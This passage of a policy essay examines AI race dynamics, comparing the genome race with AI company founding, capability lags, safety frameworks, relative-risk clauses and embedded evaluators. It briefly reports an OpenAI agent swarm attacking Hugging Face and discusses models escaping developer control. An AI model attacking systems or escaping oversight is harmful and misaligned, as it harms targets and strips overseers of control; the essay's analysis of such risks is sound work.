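| Scientific publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least some evidence linking the gene to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Strong evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate Celera's effect. The public project had targeted some genes that doctors already cared about, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising and had fewer publications even before anyone sequenced them. Allowing for this, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

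She also checked the result by following each gene over time. Publications about Celera's genes rose in the first year after the genes became freely available and stayed higher, so scientists were not just saving up papers until the restrictions ended.

She then compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene did not predict when it was released. Scientists were soon publishing about the two groups at similar rates, but in 2009 they still knew less about what the genes released in 2003 did. This pattern is consistent with each extra year under Celera's control permanently setting research on a gene back by a year. If so, Celera's early sequencing did little for this kind of research until the public project released the same genes.

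So it mattered who sequenced a gene first, even though everyone knew the gene would be free within two years. One reason may be that a company with an idea for a test had to reveal it to Celera, which developed genetic products of its own. Some academics were unsure what Celera's terms allowed, and one scientist told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

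The study estimates how much research was lost because Celera's genes were not in the public domain from the start. It does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera, because, as Williams points out, faster sequencing may have made up for the loss. A rough calculation supports her. Celera's genes were 6 per cent of the total, so losing 20 to 30 per cent of the work on them means losing 1 to 2 per cent of the work on all genes, if all genes are equally important. Over the nine years she studied, that is one or two months of research. If Celera's challenge sped up the sequencing of the rest of the genome by even half a year, science probably gained on balance.

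The loss may be smaller still, because some researchers deterred by Celera's terms may have worked on other genes instead. Williams suggests that a government could have kept Celera's speed without its restrictions by paying the company a fixed reward and releasing its data.

### How far two cases go

The two cases show that a project begun as a defence against one enemy can continue after that enemy drops out, and that a private rival can change both a public project's schedule and what other people are allowed to do with the result. Two cases are too few to establish how often either happens. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the whole early history of nuclear control as a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how the people involved made their decisions rather than relying on the outcome.

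These two cases are also a biased sample. People remember the bomb and the genome because both projects succeeded and had a clear finish. Historians write less about races that died out or never started. Cases of successful restraint, such as the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, would give a different impression.

*Are you really in a race?* also describes several false alarms. In the 1970s, for instance, the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme partly because it assumed the United States was cheating on a ban, although President Nixon had closed the American programme. The essay's examples were chosen because they were mistakes, however, and it acknowledges that governments have sometimes underestimated their rivals, as the Americans did before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

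The race to build the atomic bomb was much more secret than the race to sequence the human genome, and AI development falls somewhere in between. The Allies could not tell that Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb, and Soviet spies learned much more about the Allied project than the Allies realised. Scientists in the public genome project posted their results every day, where Celera could read them.

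Governments ran the bomb projects and decided how to use the weapon, regardless of what the scientists had hoped. In the genome race, a publicly funded project competed with a company and ended the company's control of the genome sequence by completing its own and releasing it for free. Private companies do most AI development, so a government that wanted to influence the outcome would have to regulate them or start its own project.

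The United States had a complete monopoly on the bomb for four years, while Celera's monopoly covered a small share of the genome and had a known end. Researchers everywhere benefited when the public project caught up with Celera, but when the Soviet Union caught up with the United States, a second government could destroy cities. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra bombs bring little advantage once a country can be sure of striking back, and they see no similar plateau for AI. A company or country that fell behind in AI might therefore have to keep racing long after matching the leader's first success.

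## Did founding safety-minded AI companies speed up the field?

The Human Genome Project had a published finishing date that visibly moved after Celera entered, but AI has no such date. So judging whether safety-minded companies brought powerful AI closer requires looking at why their founders started them, how competitors responded, and what other researchers were already doing.

### Each founder distrusted the last

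DeepMind started in London in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, written before ChatGPT came out, suggests that the founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could take their time checking the work because no one would be racing them. The essay calls this speculation, but Demis Hassabis, another founder, has said that close to superintelligence it might be best to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail. A company can comfortably pause like that only if no competitor is close behind.

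Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave others a reason to start a rival. In the May 2015 email quoted earlier, Altman told Musk it would be good for someone other than Google to develop AI first, and they announced OpenAI that December.

Musk gave a similar account in April 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified that OpenAI grew out of a conversation with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's. Musk said Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time. Altman testified that the co-founders had refused to let Musk control OpenAI's planned for-profit company because they thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence (Michigan Public, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

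Musk and Altman both had reasons to present themselves well. Musk sought up to $134 billion in damages and Altman's removal, but the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). Still, they agreed that fear of Google motivated OpenAI's founding, and the 2015 email, written before their dispute, supports this.

Competing with Google soon became expensive. Much of Musk's testimony concerned how the founders fell out over raising enough money to keep up, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk lost confidence that OpenAI could compete, left its board in 2018, and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Altman told the court that Musk was acting out of jealousy (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). If so, not every new company came from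 worries about safety.

Founding Anthropic did speed up the field. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start it in 2021 and presented it as a more safety-conscious alternative. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence. They planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

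DeepMind was meant to make a race unnecessary, but its founding helped inspire OpenAI, and by 2024 people from OpenAI had started at least three more companies. Based on their model, Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge. OpenAI promises in its Charter to help a safety-minded rival that is close to success, but the people who lost faith in OpenAI built new companies instead.

A new company does not always increase the total amount of research. Anthropic's founders would probably have kept building language models at OpenAI. But Anthropic also raised $580 million in 2022, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most of it came from people in the movements most worried about AI, who found the safety pitch convincing. Few of them would have given the same money to an ordinary AI company, so that money was probably new to the field.

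### What happened after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's managers declared a "code red". In February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and in April it merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Microsoft had meanwhile agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. In September 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

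Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had not opened it to the general public. Google already knew how to build a chatbot, but it learned from ChatGPT's release how much business it might lose by waiting. This is the clearest evidence that a mission-driven developer sped up its rivals.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and by the time of the trial investors valued the company at $852 billion. Investors also put money into companies with no connection to OpenAI. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and $65 billion that July, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These figures cannot show how much investment OpenAI caused, because investors would have backed a profitable technology whoever had demonstrated it first. But they suggest that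 the date of the first convincing demonstration mattered a great deal.

Safety researchers also gave the field some of its most useful methods. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They meant it as a step toward systems that do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that continued a text into one that answered questions helpfully, and its competitors did the same. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI, including several future founders of Anthropic, published "scaling laws", measurements showing that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. Any company with enough money could now estimate how much better a larger model would perform.

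### What other researchers were already doing

OpenAI's GPT models use a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and anyone could have tried making it bigger. By the end of 2021, companies in the United States, China, South Korea and Israel had built large language models. CAISI notes that researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 and began releasing its models in March 2021. That was twenty months before ChatGPT but ten months after OpenAI described GPT-3 and showed what such a model could do, so Z.ai's early start is weak evidence that China would have taken this path without an example to follow.

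Computing power was becoming cheaper too. The amount a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $25 million in five years, even if nobody improved the methods. A field that started later would therefore have advanced faster, and the initial delay would have shrunk over time.

Large language models would very likely have appeared eventually without OpenAI, because the methods were published and chips were getting cheaper. But that doesn't explain why Google would have hurried to release a chatbot. Google had a profitable search business that chatbots might damage, and it had already kept its language model LaMDA from the public for a year and a half. OpenAI therefore very probably brought the commercial race forward, but the evidence that it brought the underlying science forward is weaker.

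### How quickly rivals could replace a leader now

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then held the top place in turn through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. That overstates the turnover among companies, because the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, OpenAI's o1, led for another 98, so the company held the lead for more than six consecutive months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a new leader, even when the increase is smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

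Another measure of replaceability is how long followers take to match the leaders' earlier models. Some estimates of this lag cover Chinese models, and others cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two groups overlap heavily because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. On a stricter test of what counts as catching up, the 2026 average was six months. Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of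 4.4 months for open-weight models by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). On cyber tasks alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. In the latest estimate, from late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightened access to chips.

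| Followers | Date of the data | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Released April 2026 | 8 | CAISI, in The Decoder |
| Open-weight models | September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
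| Chinese models | November 2026 | Up to 9, as a projection | Tom's Hardware |

Some reports measure the gap in test scores, which makes it look smaller because a few points near the top of a test can take months to gain. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites an October 2026 analysis based on one benchmark, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4.

Most of these figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, because they compare publicly available models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep a model for months before releasing it, while Z.ai probably releases its models within days. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests.

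Even so, if a leading company closed today, it would leave only a small gap at first. Its American competitors would fill most of it within weeks or a few months, and many other companies are behind them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with China's "rotating cast of dozens". If any one Chinese company withdrew, that wouldn't change much either.

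### Why this says little about 2015

Measuring the gaps between companies cannot show whether OpenAI sped up the whole field. Suppose that, without OpenAI, every company would have reached each level of capability three years later. A model like GPT-4 would have appeared in 2026 instead of 2023, but the companies might still have overtaken each other every seven weeks, and Chinese models might still have been seven months behind.

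A founder can have a large effect at the start of a field and almost none ten years later, when others can do everything the founder's company does. Rivals today have trained staff, data centres, investors and proof that the technology sells. In 2015 they had much less of each, and they owe part of what they have now to OpenAI.

Followers also rely on the leading companies' work. One way they use it is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies have made great leaps this way, which several of them dispute. It lists tighter protection against distillation as one reason these companies may fall further behind. If the leading companies disappeared, followers would lose access to those answers and would have to find out for themselves which ideas were worth a large investment.

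The first "reasoning" models show how much it can matter when one company demonstrates a method. OpenAI released them in September 2024, after training them to work through a problem at length before answering. Many researchers had tried similar ideas, but companies invested heavily in the approach only after OpenAI showed that it worked. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of training.

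If the demonstration had come a year later and models had improved by only 6 points in the meantime, the frontier would have been 8 points lower at the end of that year, or about seven months behind at the faster pace. This is probably close to the most that OpenAI's demonstration could have advanced the field, since it assumes that nobody else would have succeeded within the year. DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's first, though it had OpenAI's example to work from.

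### Estimates of the other histories

People who have tried to put a number on the effect disagree by years, partly because they imagine different things being absent.

The highest estimate came from a participant in an online debate about Anthropic, who guessed that artificial general intelligence would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all to stop. The participant argued that nobody else pursues it as effectively, and that most other companies either copy these three or follow dead ends.

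Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6. None of the three leading companies passed that score until December 2025, so Meta was about four months behind them. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.9. If all three companies had stopped that month, it would have set the field back about four months immediately. Any further delay would have come from slower progress afterwards.

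Suppose the three companies would have gained another 28 points in two years. The remaining companies, starting from Muse Spark, would have to gain about 31 to reach the same level. To arrive five years late, they would have to take seven years, gaining about 4.5 points a year, which is a third of the recent pace and slower than models without reasoning improved. Such a slowdown could happen if most of the field's ideas come from the three leaders, or if their decision to stop frightened investors and governments. It is hard to believe if Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies would hire the leaders' staff. The guess of five to ten years therefore looks high for a stop by three companies alone, though a delay of a year or two seems quite possible.

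Another participant in these debates considered a world without Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whose writing about superintelligence influenced several founders, and guessed that AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind where it was, with different companies leading and less work on safety. Thinking computers were already a common subject in philosophy and science fiction, so ambitious engineers would have had the idea of building them anyway.

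A third writer imagined a history without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In it, developers reach the computing scale of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and that of GPT-4 in 2026, both about three years later than in reality. By 2028 they have mostly caught up, because they can spend billions on newer chips as soon as they notice that larger models work better. Hardly anyone has prepared for the dangers by then. The writer calls the story fiction, not evidence, but it raises a serious difficulty for people who regret the founding of these companies. A delay helps most if researchers use the time to prepare, and fewer might have done so if no major company had worried about safety.

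The Astral Codex Ten essay similarly argues that a campaign to shame existing AI companies would do most harm to those that can feel shame. It asks whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. These dates are invented, and the essay acknowledges that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, in which case the extra thirty years could transform safety research. Whether it is worth losing the most careful company depends on how far behind the others are, and the lag data now suggest months rather than decades.

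### Technologies that nobody pursued

All these estimates assume that somebody would have built powerful AI eventually. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has challenged the underlying idea that people always build what is feasible and valuable. She lists technologies that people abandoned or held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and some kinds of genetic modification. She also points to vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines for about three decades.

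Her cases disprove the claim that a useful technology always arrives on schedule. They are less helpful in judging what would have happened if OpenAI's founders had not started it. In most of her cases, a law, a regulator or a strong professional norm held everyone back at once. AI had no such restraint in 2015, and a few people declining to start a company would not have created one. Also, no company could expect the profits from human cloning that Google could expect from better AI.

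But the cases weaken the reasoning in Altman's email. He treated AI as unstoppable when hardly anyone had tried to restrain it. In 2015 AI companies had no products like ChatGPT to defend, and governments did not yet treat the technology as a race between nations. A campaign for binding limits would have faced far less opposition then than one does now, though it might well have failed.

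## Do other AI companies copy a leader's safety practices?

A company that speeds up its field might still make the field safer if its rivals adopt its precautions. Amodei calls this a race to the top. In November 2026 he described it as part of the theory that led to Anthropic's founding.

Amodei expects Anthropic to influence other AI companies in several ways. Competitors can use its safety techniques once it publishes them. Responsible practices attract good staff, and sometimes customers and favourable press, so rivals match them to avoid losing out. When a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can oversee the industry better. He says he does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

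His main evidence comes from recruiting. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. He doesn't name a rival or a practice, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts recruits.

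Amodei admits that a leading company accelerates the field, which counts against this strategy, but he adds that a leader can also do more to raise other companies' standards. In a footnote he says that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully, but he doesn't estimate how much less. If a company in second place could inspire most of the imitation that a leader would, it would have little reason to accept the extra acceleration that comes with leading.

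### How safety frameworks spread

Among safety practices, frontier safety frameworks offer the best test of Amodei's claim because companies publish them with dates. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI followed that December with a framework that barred further work on any model that still posed a "critical" danger after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

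Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published one, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Ten of them had signed in Seoul. The signatories that had not published one included IBM, Samsung, France's Mistral and Z.ai, the Chinese company described earlier.

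OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, when nobody had set them a deadline, so they may have been imitating Anthropic or competing with it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, probably to meet the deadline set at Seoul.

Laws then made the practice mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for a similar document. SB 53 largely lets each company decide how strong its safeguards should be. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. He fears that a company could write one document for the law and another that it intends to follow.

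The companies' safety frameworks are similar in outline, and most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. They differ in how firmly they bind the company. Google DeepMind calls its security levels recommendations. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model, which is hard to establish when several companies have similar models.

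Independent assessors have given all of them low marks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed companies about their safety practices for an index published that July. The index gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI each got a D. These grades cover much more than frameworks, and the institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and has strong views about the industry.

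In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, scoring twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. So companies copied the idea of a framework much more readily than its strictest contents, and even complete copying would have left large gaps. Followers also fell short of their leaders in the laboratory experiments on leading by example.

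### Permission to follow a rival down

Frameworks have also become weaker in one respect as they spread. Companies often measure a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. This is usually sensible, but Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to how dangerous their models are compared with competitors' models. One careless rival could therefore give the others grounds to relax their safeguards.

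| Company | First framework | What later became of its relative-risk clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | October 2024: might lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no such clause | April 2025: could adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
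| Google DeepMind | May 2024: no such clause | February 2025: adoption may depend on what others do. September 2025: line removed, but security may be lower if rivals' similar models have less |
| Meta | February 2025: counts only dangers that its own model "uniquely" enables | – |
| Microsoft | February 2025: considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | – |
| Amazon | February 2025: considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | – |

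Anthropic adopted its broad exception clause four months before Google DeepMind adopted its own and six months before OpenAI did. If the order of publication is evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's precautions, it is also evidence that they copied the exception. But all three companies faced the same competition and may have come up with the exception independently.

OpenAI attached the stricter conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act, but not to keep stronger safeguards than its rival.

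The case for such clauses rests on weakest-link risk. If an attacker can already use an unguarded model, a second company's safeguards may cost it money without protecting anyone. Williams and colleagues accept that this argument sounds reasonable, but show that it holds only under many conditions.

A company must first know that its rival's model is as capable as its own. Companies struggle to measure capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The company must then establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but rivals keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider may not detect them by using the model. A company that wants to cut costs may also be inclined to underestimate its rival's precautions.

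One unguarded model makes other companies' safeguards useless only if attackers know about it and find it easy to use. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models and one has no safeguards. An informed attacker goes straight to that model, so a second company dropping its safeguards makes no difference. But an attacker who picks a model at random finds an unguarded one a quarter of the time, or half the time if a second company drops its safeguards. Attackers may also gain by using two models together, if one is good at a step where the other fails.

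Other dangers grow with each unsafe model. If one company's chatbot gives harmful medical advice, more people are hurt when a second company's chatbot does the same. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second model like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might share code or strategies.

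The increases can also add up. If five companies each accept adding one percentage point of risk, together they add about five points, even though each has followed its own rule. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. In a faster version, one company abandons its safeguards and the rest follow at once.

An airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it needed fewer safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare risks, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. A company that measured itself against its most careful competitor would be pushed to raise its safety standards, but the AI clauses use the least careful competitor instead.

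Some dependence on rivals can be useful, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, but the firms in that model return to the slower pace once they are level again. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote set conditions for loosening safeguards but include no promise to restore them when the rival improves.

### The leader lowers its own bar

Anthropic has also changed its rules without pointing to a particular rival. In May 2025 it introduced its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The safety researcher Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform* that Anthropic had quietly narrowed the theft requirement about a week earlier, so that the protections no longer had to stop employees who already had any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor.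 Greenblatt wasn't sure it was, because the company had not explained how many employees could get such access.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The relative-risk clause had already applied this reasoning to safeguards, and the new policy applies it to development itself.

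That argument is consistent with the simple race models, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But in Epoch AI's record of the best available AI models, the top place changes hands about every seven weeks. A promise that depends on a significant lead may therefore seldom apply, and other companies can't be expected to copy a pause that the leader will probably never make.

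Amodei makes a more general promise in his November essay. He believes Anthropic can build AI safely and writes that it would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how the company would recognise that it was wrong. A promise based on a company's own judgement is much harder for outsiders to check than a published threshold, which at least lets them see when the company has crossed it.

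The new policy did bring more disclosure, since Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August 2026 edition, he admits he was wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He has also found useful material in OpenAI's risk reports and sometimes in Google's. So publishing risk reports has spread further than promising to pause, perhaps because a company gives up less by doing it.

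### Outside evaluators inside the company

A more recent case came in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like" access, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

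OpenAI had used outside testers for years. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, it reported giving early versions of its o3 model to groups including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. OpenAI described its general approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), ten months before Altman's promise. Anthropic added continuing access to its inner workings, which OpenAI then promised to match.

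Earlier investigations show why that matters. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and another researcher investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers.

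Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give METR's staff employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. A Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

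OpenAI named four assessors in November. The terms below come from NDTV, the assessors' own announcements and press reports on them.

| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
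| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training data, and mainly pre-approved employees | Can't use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

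METR will also study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will help OpenAI's researchers understand and correct their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work.

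Altman promised employee-like access, but Transluce, the nonprofit doing the assessment, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. It may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details.

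In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, where they might learn what they had failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones was harsher, but its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners but concludes that it has not met Altman's commitment.

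Anthropic has done more, but less than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. METR's first embedded assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators report that they could freely share their broad conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the stated grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Two of Anthropic's aims conflict here, because showing the public more about how it works may also help its rivals catch up.

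NPR reports that the assessment, despite its redactions, raised concern about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. This is the best support so far for Amodei's claim that published risk analysis improves public oversight.

### Imitation or a common cause

OpenAI might have admitted evaluators without Anthropic's example. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason to slow the field down, and OpenAI had even stronger reason to respond because the agents were its own. Government pressure was growing too. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that the White House had sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models, which he considers voluntary in name only. At the end of September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with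 outside auditors or evaluators.

OpenAI's explanation changed over these months. In September Altman used Anthropic's standard of employee-like access. In November the company linked its assessments to the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* shows. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and suspects it was retreating to the weaker of its two promises. California had just sued OpenAI over what the state called a loss of control, but the lawsuit probably doesn't explain the agreements, because Reuters had reported on the negotiations a month earlier.

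The attack and political pressure probably made some kind of outside scrutiny hard to refuse, and Anthropic's example probably determined what Altman promised and when. The example had less influence on what OpenAI delivered two months later. The causes would be easier to separate if we knew whether companies that faced the same political pressure, but not the same competition for staff, also adopted embedded evaluators.

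Imitation and law are also hard to separate because one can lead to the other. The companies in Seoul promised to write the kind of document that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, and California's SB 53 later made such documents compulsory. A leader's practice can show legislators that a rule is workable, and the law can then reach companies that would not have copied the practice themselves. If that happened here, counting only the companies that imitated Anthropic voluntarily understates its influence. But a law built on existing company practice, like SB 53, may require little more than the companies already do.

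### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz accepts that companies copy one another, but he objects that Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate", so rivals that matched it would still be unsafe. Meanwhile, he argues, Anthropic's progress toward superintelligence encourages those rivals to race there too. He also uses Amodei's footnote against him, to argue that a company can set a good example from second place.

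This reflects a disagreement about the danger itself. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. On that view, good practice at one company is worth spreading even if it needs improvement. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones. If he is right, the companies could all faithfully copy each other's safety practices and still fail to make those systems safe.

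The benefit of copying a leader depends heavily on the leader's own standard. In the earlier weakest-link example, with three developers at 20 per cent risk and each month of delay worth 0.375 percentage points, the gain would outweigh up to 40 months of acceleration if all three copied a leader with a 5 per cent risk. If the leader's risk was 15 per cent, the gain would outweigh only about 13 months. It would outweigh less than seven if the three adopted only half of that leader's improvement, as the partial copying of frameworks suggests they might.

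## What happened when one AI company held back

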